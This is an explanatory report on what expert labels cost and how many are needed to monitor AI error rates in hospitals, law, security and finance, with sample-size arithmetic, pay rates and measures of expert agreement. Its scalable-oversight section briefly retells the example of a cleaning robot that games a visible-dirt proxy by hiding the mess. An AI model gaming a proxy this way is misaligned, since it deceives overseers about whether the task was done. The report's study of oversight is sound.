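# The cost of expert labels and the monitoring of AI in medicine, law, security and finance

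## What expert labels are and what oversight uses them for

Professionals in medicine, law, computer security and finance now use AI systems whose output a layperson cannot check. To find out how well such a system works, an organisation needs someone qualified to read a sample of the output and record whether each item is right. Each recorded judgement is an expert label. Expert labels are expensive, experts often disagree about them, and a label that was correct last year may be wrong now. How much an organisation knows about its AI therefore depends heavily on how many labels it can pay for and keep current.

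Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened during the stay and what should happen next. About 5% of the drafts contain a mistake or omission that could change the patient's care, but the hospital does not know this figure. It needs to find out how often the assistant is wrong, using the drafts, the patient records and a staff of busy doctors.

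Hospitals already use or test assistants of this kind. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot with 11 physicians at Stanford Health Care. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested the drafting tool built into a Dutch academic hospital's record system. Two clinicians read each of 292 AI summaries, without knowing whether an AI or a physician had written it, and said whether they would trust it for routine care. Both trusted it in 249 cases, both rejected it in 9, and they disagreed on the other 34. If a rejected summary counts as an error, the error rate is 3.1% when both clinicians must reject it and 14.7% when one rejection is enough.

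A rate near 5% also appears in a related task. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an automatic grader marked 78 of a model's 1,664 answers about patients' records as wrong (4.7%). An oncologist then reviewed all 78 to judge whether the errors mattered clinically.

An expert label is a qualified professional's recorded judgement of one case or one AI output, used as the standard for training or checking a system. The reference standard is the answer that counts as correct when someone scores the system. It can be one expert's label, a panel's vote or a later event such as a biopsy result. A panel needs several labels for each answer. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), seven physicians judged whether each of 60 AI summaries contained three key facts that senior doctors had picked out beforehand,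 and the majority vote decided each answer. The 180 answers required 1,260 judgements.

A reference standard also needs a definition of error, and the choice of definition can change the result substantially. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that, of 100 GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits, 10% contained inaccuracies, 42% contained invented information and 47% omitted relevant information. Only a third had none of these errors, yet the average potential for harm was low, at 0.57 on a scale that runs to 7. The result also depends on what the expert can see. The Dutch clinicians saw the summaries but not the full patient records, so they could have missed a plausible but incorrect date or dose.

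Oversight is all the checking and correcting that people do on an AI system, before and after it goes into use. Monitoring is the part of oversight that repeatedly measures the system's error rate while it is in use. A hospital where a doctor reads, edits and signs every draft has oversight, but it has no monitoring unless someone also measures the error rate. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a paediatric emergency department where doctors edited 48 of 58 AI drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but caught only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. Someone who counted only the edits would have thought the doctors were reviewing carefully and missed the 16 wrong expansions that remained. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight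 but rarely specifies how to tell whether it is working.

### The jobs that need labels

Labels are first used in training, when a developer gives a model cases together with the right answers, which somebody has to supply. Hudson, James and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, trained models on 1,876 summaries that clinicians had graded, so that the models could recognise good content without a clinician.

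Before release, the developer or the hospital tests the system on cases it has not seen. Testing the AI alone is often not enough, because the hospital is choosing between the AI and its own doctors. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which reviewers judged 645 AI summaries and 649 written by clinicians. They gave 26.2% of the AI's clinical summaries a score of 3 or more for potential harm, against 45.1% of the clinicians'. The AI's figure would have looked alarming without the clinicians' figure beside it, but the comparison roughly doubled the number of summaries the reviewers had to read.

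Monitoring repeats the measurement after release, since the vendor may change the model or the hospital may start using it on a new ward. User reports can't replace this measurement. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, followed an assistant at a European university hospital from a pilot with 28 physicians to 1,028 users, and the volume of feedback fell once use became routine. Less feedback may mean fewer errors or less interest in reporting them, and the only way to find out is to have someone label a sample of the assistant's output.

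Incidents need a different kind of label. When a patient is harmed, someone has to decide whether the draft was wrong and whether the error contributed to the harm. In August 2026 the patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such reports can show that a type of error exists but not how often it occurs, because nobody reports the summaries that were fine.

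Labels also calibrate automatic checks. A program that looks for errors is cheap to run on every summary, but its error count is hard to interpret until someone has compared its results with expert judgement. That comparison may rest on a small sample. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a detector, built by researchers at a seven-hospital system, that splits summaries into single facts and looks for invented ones. It agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 facts, all from five summaries. The researchers then ran it on 671 more summaries, where it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts.

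The second sample is huge, but its interpretation depends on those five summaries. The detector and the physicians differed on about 3% of facts. If they differed that often across the whole sample, and all the detector's mistakes ran in one direction, the true rate could be nearer 9% or nearer 15%. Facts from the same summary also tend to be right or wrong together, so 295 of them carry less information than 295 facts from different patients would. In a larger comparison, *CareTransition-Audit* (Dasula, Desikan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as auditors against clinicians' labels on 50 discharge summaries, using a checklist of 46 questions. Even the best models reached only moderate agreement with the clinicians.

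### What the expert judges in each profession

In medicine a label may be a diagnosis, or a judgment that a summary is safe to send. Grolleau and colleagues describe a case that shows why a clinician has to check the summary. A patient had switched from one blood thinner, fondaparinux, to another, apixaban, but the AI summary said only that the patient had started apixaban. Because the patient was on apixaban, a layperson could easily have approved the sentence. A doctor would see that it leaves the next doctor unaware of the earlier treatment and the reason for the change, which may have been that the first drug failed.

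A lawyer's label records whether a reading of the law is correct. Laypeople can confirm that a cited case exists and that the quoted words appear in it. They have much more trouble telling whether the case binds the court in question or whether a later ruling narrowed it.

Security experts decide whether a flaw in a program is a real vulnerability, or whether an alert was caused by an attack or by an administrator working late. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, expect good labels for subtly insecure code to be extremely expensive, especially where AI-written software looks different from code in which people have found flaws before.

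In finance, the label marks a payment as fraudulent or a customer's transactions as suspicious enough to report. Cardholders settle some fraud cases by disputing a charge, which provides an outcome label, one that comes from events rather than a paid judgement. Money laundering produces no such dispute, so an analyst who knows what normal business looks like for that kind of customer has to judge whether the transactions are suspicious.

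### How many labels a measurement takes

Suppose the hospital draws n summaries at random and a doctor labels each one correctly. The share of errors in the sample will miss the true rate p by some amount. The typical size of the miss, the standard error, is √(p(1−p)/n), and about 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. If the hospital wants that distance to be no more than d, it sets d = z√(p(1−p)/n), with z = 1.96, and solves for n:

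n = z²p(1−p)/d²

*Sample size calculation for prevalence studies using Scalex and ScalaR calculators* (Naing, Bin Nordin and colleagues, 2022) gives this formula for estimating any proportion. For the hospital, p is 0.05 and d is 0.01. With z² at 3.8416 and p(1−p) at 0.0475, n is 1,824.8. The hospital therefore needs about 1,825 labelled summaries to report an error rate of 5%, plus or minus one percentage point, and can expect to find about 91 errors among them.

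The number of labels depends most on the margin d, because the formula squares it. A margin of half a point would take about 7,300 labels, while 2.5 points takes only 292, the size of the Dutch study. For rates under 10%, Naing and colleagues suggest a margin of half the expected rate in a small study, which is 2.5 points here, or a quarter of it in a large one. But with an interval from 2.5% to 7.5%, the hospital can't tell whether one draft in 40 is wrong or one in 13. Evaluations of 100 cases are common (Kornblith's and *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) are two examples), and with 100 cases the margin around a 5% rate is more than four points.

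The formula requires a value for p, the very rate the hospital is trying to estimate. A one-point margin would take 3,458 labels if the true rate were 10%, but only 753 if it were 2%. Naing and colleagues recommend taking a value from earlier studies of similar populations or from a pilot. If several values are plausible, they use the one that gives the largest sample.

The Dutch hospital discharged 1,065 patients in the week of the study, or roughly 4,600 a month, so 1,825 labels would mean reading about two in every five summaries for a month. If the hospital wants to know only the rate for that month's summaries, not the assistant's underlying rate, a finite population correction lowers the number to about 1,300. Detecting change is harder because the difference between two measurements of 1,825 labels each has a margin of about 1.4 points, compared with one point for each measurement,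 so a rise from 5% to 6% could easily go unnoticed. The formula also assumes random sampling. If the hospital samples summaries in clusters, say from a few wards, it has to multiply n by a "design effect" to account for similarities between cases in the same cluster.

The 1,825 labels also give only one rate for the whole hospital. That rate could be 5% while the rate in neurology is 12%. To report a rate for each department with a one-point margin, the hospital needs a separate sample from each. At a 5% rate, 16 departments would need 29,200 labels, which is more than six months of discharges. Patient groups, such as children or people who speak another language, would also need separate samples. Mehri and colleagues break down their results by department, with samples ranging from 3 summaries in dentistry to 61 in internal medicine. With 61 cases, the margin around a 5% rate is about 5.5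 points, and 3 cases are too few for a useful estimate.

Rare and serious errors need a different calculation, because the sample may well contain none. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presents the rule of three for surgeons who reported series of operations without a complication. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n. The rule holds because an event with rate p has probability (1−p)ⁿ of not happening in n cases, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n.

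In the paediatric emergency trial, reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of 117 final records. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 2.6%, or 5.2% for the 58 AI-drafted records alone. If the hospital labels its 1,825 summaries and finds no life-threatening error, the rate could be as high as about one in 600, which is seven or eight patients a month at 4,600 discharges. To lower that upper limit to one in 10,000, the hospital would have to label 30,000 summaries and find no such error.

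### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers found the same shortage when considering how to train AI agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls this the problem of scalable oversight. The designer knows the right objective, or can at least consult a person about it, but lacks the resources to do so often. In the paper's example, an office-cleaning robot would ideally be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that learns only from visible dirt may score well by covering up the mess.

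Amodei and colleagues proposed making better use of limited oversight by combining a few checks against the true standard with frequent checks against an imperfect proxy, and learning when the proxy is valid. They also suggested "distant supervision", in which people supply general rules or overall statistics instead of judging single cases. The hallucination detector follows the same pattern of few checks against the true standard, with only five summaries checked by physicians.

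The term has since changed meaning. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), it means supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the problem to both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behaviour. Mallen and Belrose return to the 2016 version and treat it as a quantitative problem of making high-quality supervision cheaper. That version fits the hospital best. Its doctors can judge a discharge summary if they have the record and enough time, but 1,825 such readings at a specialist's hourly rate are expensive, and monitoring means paying for them repeatedly.

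## What an expert label costs

Most of the cost of labelling each of the hospital's 1,825 summaries is the expert's hourly rate multiplied by the time each reading takes and the number of experts who read the summary. Suppose a doctor earns $180 an hour and needs ten minutes to check a discharge summary against the patient's record, so that one reading costs $30. The hospital wants two doctors to read each summary independently, because a single doctor's verdict is too unreliable to serve as the standard. Each labelled summary therefore costs $60, and a round of 1,825 costs $109,500 and takes 608 hours of doctors' time. The round gives the hospital one measurement of its error rate, plus or minus one percentage point.

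Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use similar arithmetic. Their method chooses which cases experts should label when someone wants to test a model grader, an AI model that scores another model's output. They calculate the saving as labels avoided × hours per label × hourly rate. A hospital would have other things to pay for as well, and a fuller formula for the cost of one case is

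C = (1 + m)(k·t·w + a·s) + F/n

Here w is the hourly rate, t the hours per case and k the number of readers. The readers disagree on a share a of the cases, and each disagreement costs s to settle. A platform that supplies the readers adds a fee m, as a fraction of what it pays them. F is the fixed cost of finding the readers, checking their credentials, training them and giving them secure access to the records, spread over n cases.

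The $60 figure is a minimum because it sets m, a and F to zero. Adjudication, which settles disagreements, would not raise it much. If the hospital's doctors disagreed on 11.6% of summaries, as the two clinicians in the Dutch study did, and a third doctor settled each case for another $30, the round would cost about $6,400 more.

### Minutes per case

The ten-minute figure is an assumption. Reading times in published studies range from under three minutes to over 45. In *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019), doctors took an average of 2.54 minutes to answer a question about a trial report. Annotators in *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023) spent 10 to 20 minutes on each item. *CancerGUIDE* (2025) tests whether models recommend the treatment that US cancer guidelines call for. For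 that study, 13 oncologists labelled 121 patient notes and spent 46.5 minutes on each. The notes averaged nearly 55,000 characters, or about 9,000 words.

A short discharge summary may be based on a long record. If the hospital's doctors had to read as much as the oncologists did to be sure that a draft left nothing out, each labelled summary would cost $279 and the round about $509,000. The hospital could save most of that by showing its doctors only the summary, as the Dutch researchers did, but the doctors would then miss errors that sound plausible.

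Projects save money most visibly by limiting how many experts read each case. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested AI on the records of patients with a blood cancer, and two oncologists from a pool of four read each patient's records in the main group. *CancerGUIDE* had only 11 of its 121 notes read twice. At its stated cost of $500 an hour, a second reading of the other 110 would have added about $42,600.

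### Advertised pay by profession

AI developers buy expert judgement through platforms that recruit professionals for part-time contracts and advertise hourly rates. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects these advertisements from public job boards and computes each platform's median rate. On 4 December 2026, the highest and lowest medians in four fields, for roles anywhere in the world, were as follows:

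| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Ratio | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7.1 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 | 18 |

The $180 in the hospital example is therefore the highest platform median for medicine. A hospital that found doctors at the lowest, $37, would pay about $22,500 for the round, though it probably wouldn't get the same doctors. "Medicine and nursing" is a wide category, and a platform's median depends on whether it is recruiting student nurses or surgeons that month. The medians also describe open advertisements, so they don't show how many hours anyone worked at those rates.

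Location explains part of the spread. *Data Annotation Costs by Country* (Li, 2026) cites a Rest of World report that lawyers, architects and engineers who train AI in China earn 100 to 500 yuan ($15 to $74) for a task that takes a few hours. A recruiter offered a South African with a new PhD $37 an hour. But large gaps remain among roles open to US residents. In the rate card's combined category of law, medicine and finance, Surge AI's median for such roles was $300, 12.5 times Volga Partners' median of $24. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. Some of these roles are also open worldwide, so location may still account for part of these gaps.

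Seniority and specialism also affect pay. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) reported a median of $50 an hour across all AI training work, including transcription and surveys. The platform DataAnnotation offered physicians $60 to $125 or more in September 2026, according to Li, and Mercor, one of the largest of these companies, offered financial crime analysts $75 to $100. Mercor said its average contracted rate was $112. A month later, EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* put the average at $110.

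The headline rates are higher because they come from single advertisements. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) repeats an October 2026 Bloomberg report that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, specialists in condensed matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120. The $400 rate is almost three times the highest platform median for law. A buyer who needs a civil rights attorney may well have to pay that much, but the rate is a poor estimate of what lawyers in general cost.

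Unell and colleagues give a still higher figure for oncologists, whose labelling they say can cost up to $500 an hour. They cite *CancerGUIDE*, an earlier dataset with the same first author. Its description gives $500 as the cost of an hour from a US board-certified clinician. The figure is therefore one project's cost, not the top of a surveyed range, and it is unclear how much of the money the oncologists received. Unell and colleagues apply the same rate to a different job, rating medical texts for safety, which they assume takes five minutes per text. Each reading then costs $41.67, and their method saves $1,041.67 by avoiding 25 readings. At $180 an hour, it would save $375.

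### What the buyer pays on top

The platform rates above are all offers to workers, so they exclude any fee the customer pays the platform. Prolific, which supplies people for surveys and AI data work, lists a fee of 42.8% on top of the worker's pay for most companies and 33.3% for academic and non-profit customers. If the hospital's doctors received $180 an hour through a platform that charged the 42.8% fee, each labelled summary would cost $85.68 and the round would cost about $156,000.

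Suppliers that manage the whole job usually quote a single price, which hides how much of it goes to the labellers. Li describes one case in which both the price and the workers' pay became public. In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI's contracts paid the outsourcing firm Sama $12.50 an hour for Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text, and *Time* found that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. Sama disputed this, saying that workers could earn up to $3.74 and that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and the analysts who checked the work. Some of the gap therefore paid for things the buyer would otherwise have had to organise. This work needed no professional licence. When the labeller is a doctor, pay probably makes up a larger share of the price, because a team leader or a desk costs about the same whoever does the labelling.

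Advertised pay can also overstate what experts earn. Li notes that some platforms, including ByteDance's Xpert in China, pay nothing for work that fails review. On those platforms, a lawyer who spends three hours on a rejected task earns nothing for that time and so bears part of the cost of quality control.

Experts have to be recruited and vetted before they label anything. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese account of professionals who train AI, follows a writer whom Mercor hired. An AI interviewed her, and she signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. Each task on her first project took hours, and further reviewers then checked it. For the myeloma study, a senior haematologist first trained the four oncologists on the questions, the answer formats and when to abstain, and they recorded their answers in a purpose-built web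 application. These setup costs hardly depend on the number of cases, so they add the most per case in small evaluations. If recruiting and training took $10,000 of staff time, that would add about $5.50 per summary in a set of 1,825, but $100 per summary in a set of 100.

The software itself is cheap. Amazon's labelling service charges eight cents per reviewed item at low volumes, or $292 for the hospital's 3,650 readings.

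The cost of confidentiality is harder to estimate. The oncologists in the myeloma study read the records in the hospital's own system, which they already used in their clinical work, so access cost almost nothing. A freelance doctor on a platform would need permission, an account and probably a contract with the hospital before opening any records. Outsiders could help if names and other identifying details were removed first, but somebody has to check that the removal worked. In *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts did this even though the material came from published court judgments. After a program had anonymised the text, they went through every item and deleted what it had missed. With privileged legal documents or bank records, a buyer will often decide that outsiders can't see the material at all. It then has to use its own lawyers or analysts, and the platform rate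 is useful mainly as a measure of what their time would earn elsewhere.

### What whole datasets have cost

*LexPilot* is one of the few expert-checked datasets with a full published account of the labour. It tests whether AI models notice when a layperson asking for legal advice has left out a fact that would decide the case. The researchers took 432 Chinese civil judgments and had a model write two consultations from each, one with all the important facts and one without. Two experts with master's degrees in law checked and corrected the results. They each worked 49 hours at $15 an hour, which cost $1,470, and 16 undergraduates were paid another $560 for a preliminary study. The total was $2,030, or $4.70 per judgment.

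The hospital could not label a summary at that price, and the hourly rate is only part of the reason. At $141 an hour, the highest platform median for law, the same 98 hours would have cost $13,818, still about an eighth of the hospital's round. *LexPilot* was cheap mainly because the experts had little to decide. A court had already ruled on every claim, so the correct verdicts were available free as outcome labels. An expert took about three and a third minutes per judgment to check the model's text against it, and this check took only 24 of the 98 hours. The experts spent 30 hours sorting the undergraduates' consultations into complete and incomplete, and ten confirming that an automatic grader's results matched theirs.

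Older medical datasets cost even less per item. In the 2019 study of trial reports, doctors earned between $14 and $19 an hour. Writing a question cost 99 cents, answering it 58 cents and verifying the answer 27 cents, for a total of $1.84. For the 2023 study of medical summaries, three freelancers on Upwork earned a total of a little over $3,700 for 150 items, or about $25 for each item read by all three. Annotation on Upwork cost considerably more than on a general crowdwork site, so the researchers hired fewer people.

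At the expensive end, a 46.5-minute reading of one *CancerGUIDE* note costs $387.50 at $500 an hour. The 132 readings, including the 11 repeats, cost about $51,000. That is roughly 25 times the cost of *LexPilot*, for a little over a quarter as many cases.

The 200-fold increase in label prices across these datasets since 2019 is poor evidence that expert labels have become more expensive, because the tasks differ too much and the experts probably live in different places. Costs tracked for the same buyer over time are better evidence, but only a little is available. Goldman (2024), in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring*, quotes the head of CareYaya, which is building an AI trainer for people who care for dementia patients. His labelling costs had risen 40% in a year because the work needed gerontologists and experienced caregivers, and he was turning to healthcare students and professors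 instead. In the same article, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI assistant company, says that middle-school-level data used to be enough but developers now need experts. On that account, the price rose because buyers moved to a more expensive kind of label, not because the same labels became more expensive.

### Labelling compared with computing

A widely quoted estimate in Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* puts spending on labels at 3.1 times spending on computation. The paper adds up the estimated 2024 revenues of large labelling companies such as Scale AI (about $870 million), Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. It compares the total with the cost of the computation used to train leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

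The two sides of that ratio differ in scope. The labelling figure is the companies' total revenue, which includes their profit margins and sales to customers that train no frontier models. The computing figure covers only the cost of the final training run of each released model, which Zhu and Kang call marginal cost. It leaves out earlier experiments and failed attempts, data centres, and models that developers trained but never released. Counting these would lower the ratio and could easily push it below one. The labelling figure also leaves out developers' spending on labellers they employ directly and on smaller labelling firms, but that spending would have to be very large to make up the difference.

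Zhu and Kang's growth figures are weaker. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold from 2023 to 2024 while computing costs rose 1.3-fold, and they attribute most of the increase in labelling costs to Mercor's growth from $1 million to $100 million in annual revenue. But an extra $99 million can't cause an 88-fold rise in a total that includes Scale's $870 million. The 88 is probably an average of the companies' separate growth rates that gives small companies the same weight as large ones.

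Zhu and Kang also give two case studies. The developers of MiniMax-M1 spent about $500,000 on computation for reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. They used about 140,000 examples, so at an assumed $100 each, human labels would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computation. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, 600 examples at about $100 each would cost $60,000, against $360 for computation. Zhu and Kang point out that labels would still cost more than computation if the assumed price were ten times too high. But the calculation assumes that people labelled every example, so the $14 million is a hypothetical cost.

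The estimate shows that labelling was already a large industry in 2024, and later figures suggest that demand has kept growing. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), citing *Time*, puts spending on human data at about $1 billion a year for each major AI developer. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times story, reports that Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day. That amount would cover 36 of the hospital's rounds.

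### Whether money or qualified hours run out first

Measuring its error rate every quarter would cost the hospital $438,000 a year and take about 2,430 hours of doctors' time a year, more than one full-time post. Whether the money or the time would be harder to find depends on who is able to do the reading.

There is good evidence that money can buy professionals' time. According to 凤凰网, about 30,000 professionals work on Mercor's platform each week. At $4 million a day and $112 an hour, each works a little over eight hours a week on average. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) mentions a paediatrician at a San Francisco hospital who logs ten hours a week. Much of the supply therefore seems to be the spare time of people with other jobs, and a hospital that paid the same rates could presumably buy some of it.

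Parts of this market have too many workers. The writer in the 凤凰网 article had been working for two days when her first project stopped without warning, and a supervisor announced its cancellation some days later. EconoTimes describes an experienced contractor who still searches several platforms for open projects. A general shortage of experts should have raised Mercor's average rate, but the rate barely changed between September and October 2026. Two months is a short period, though, and an average across all professions on the platform could hide a shortage of radiologists.

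The hospital can't draw freely on that pool, however. It needs doctors who are allowed to open its records and know how its wards work, which in practice means its own staff. If they label summaries during working hours, they see fewer patients. If they do it in the evening, the hospital competes for their time with Mercor, which places doctors and lawyers with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A doctor with two free hours after a shift can work on the hospital's summaries or on a developer's training data. The hospital doesn't have to match the developer's rate, but the doctor can refuse to work for less.

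Training and monitoring compete for the same experts because both require judgements of work that can't be checked automatically. A program can check whether code runs, but as the 凤凰网 article explains, no such test exists for a financial analysis, so developers have paid professionals billions of dollars to describe good work in detail. Demand for training data is therefore strong in the same professions where organisations have to pay for judgements to monitor their AI. Developers can also justify paying more, because an hour of a doctor's time that improves a model improves it for every customer, while an hour spent labelling one hospital's drafts mostly benefits that hospital.

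It is hard to say how much this competition has raised the price of monitoring. CareYaya's 40% figure is one founder's account from 2024, and it concerns training data rather than monitoring. The single readings in *CancerGUIDE* could reflect a shortage of money, at $500 an hour, or a shortage of willing oncologists.

For material that outsiders can read, the main limit on expert labels is money. *LexPilot* recruited its two lawyers through an annotation company, and a buyer with ten times the budget could have hired twenty. For hospital records, the limit is more often doctors' time, because a bigger budget doesn't quickly add doctors with the right specialism and access, and training new ones takes years. At $60 a summary, reporting a separate error rate for each of 16 departments would cost $1.75 million a round. The hospital might be able to pay neurology's share of $109,500, but the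 work would also take 608 hours of neurologists' time. In a department with ten neurologists, that is 61 hours each, or about a week and a half of full-time reading.

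## How disagreement between experts affects a label

The hospital pays two doctors to read each summary, and they will sometimes disagree. Suppose a draft leaves out that the ward paused a patient's blood pressure tablets for two days, and one doctor rejects the draft while the other passes it. The second doctor may have overlooked the omission, or may not have seen the ward notes that record the pause. Both doctors may also have noticed the omission but disagree about whether a family doctor needs to know about a two-day pause. A more careful reading would correct the oversight and fuller records would supply the missing context, but neither would settle that last disagreement.

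Experts also contradict themselves, which suggests that some disagreement is inconsistency. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 professionals who rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard set of questions that produces a severity score from 0 to 10. Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% changed the severity category of at least one.

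The best evidence on missing context comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of AI answers to health questions, in which physicians judged whether each answer met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

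In security, two experts can disagree and both be right. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared severity scores in the US National Vulnerability Database with scores from the vendors and other bodies that register flaws. A vendor may score a flaw lower because a default setting in its product makes the flaw harder to exploit. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a similar disagreement, in which an AI assistant labelled some alerts malicious but a team of security analysts closed them as benign because the network had already blocked the traffic.

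### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two readers give the same verdict. Suppose two of the hospital's doctors read the same 100 summaries:

| | Doctor B passes | Doctor B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A passes | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| Doctor A rejects | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 94 summaries, so raw agreement is 94%. But each doctor passes 95% of summaries, so they would agree most of the time even if they chose their rejections at random. The agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the readers got from chance towards perfect agreement:

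κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is 0.035/0.095, or 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It is low because the doctors agreed on only two of the eight summaries that at least one of them rejected. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.77. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) treats this interval as the most important part of the result, because an interval that includes zero can't rule out agreement no better than chance.

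The Dutch clinicians who read 292 AI summaries had a raw agreement of 88.4%. Their kappa was between 0.28 and 0.31, depending on how many of the 34 disputed rejections each clinician made. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), two reviewers of alerts from a code-scanning tool agreed on 98.3% of them but had a kappa of 0. Almost all the alerts were genuine, so the agreement expected by chance was also 98.3%.

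Similar kappas can therefore come from very different rates of agreement. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) reports kappas of 0.23 to 0.45 for pairs of clinicians in one group. That range includes the Dutch figure, but these clinicians agreed on only 61% to 73% of alerts. A reader needs both the kappa and the percentage agreement, and preferably the table used to calculate them.

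### Agreement in the four professions

Published rates of disagreement between experts vary at least as much with the question as with the profession. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had exactly two graders. They passed 77% of the answers, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, which puts kappa a little under 0.4. HealthBench reports a lower range for agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, probably because it uses macro-F1. As *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, this score gives passes and failures equal weight however rare either is.

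Detailed criteria can raise agreement substantially. In *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had licensed physicians check 795 medical samples against criteria written for each question, and report a weighted kappa of 0.88, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. In *MKA* (2026), human raters of professional tasks agreed 99.8% of the time, because the criteria covered things like a computed value or a required field. Such criteria work well for catching a wrong date in a discharge summary, but not for judging whether the summary gives the next doctor a fair picture of the patient.

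Legal judgements are harder to reduce to checks of that kind. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) gave six people with legal training 120 extracts from invented technical documents. Three of them rated each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely the AI system was to comply with an article of the EU's AI Act. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement as kappa does but handles several raters and graded scales, was 0.651. Marino and colleagues consider this too low for strong conclusions. Alpha rose to 0.786 when one consistently strict annotator and one consistently lenient annotator were excluded.

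For one credit-scoring system, three annotators gave ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Marino and colleagues score AI models against the median rating, so the reference standard for that extract is 5. A model that agreed with the dissenting annotator's rating of 1 would be four points off.

The closest figures for finance come from broader tests of business work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations, including finance and law, compare unlabelled pieces of work by people and AI models. Each pair of graders scored 1 if they gave the same verdict, 0.5 if only one called a tie and 0 if they preferred opposite pieces. The average was 70.8%, compared with 50% if graders had tossed coins. Each comparison took over an hour, so haste is unlikely to explain the disagreement. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), two human scores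 for the same answer to a business case were within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7% of the time.

Wunder and colleagues asked security professionals to score five flaws. For each flaw, the respondents split roughly 60 to 40 on whether an attack could spread beyond the flawed component. Respondents with more years of CVSS experience were no more accurate, but those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better.

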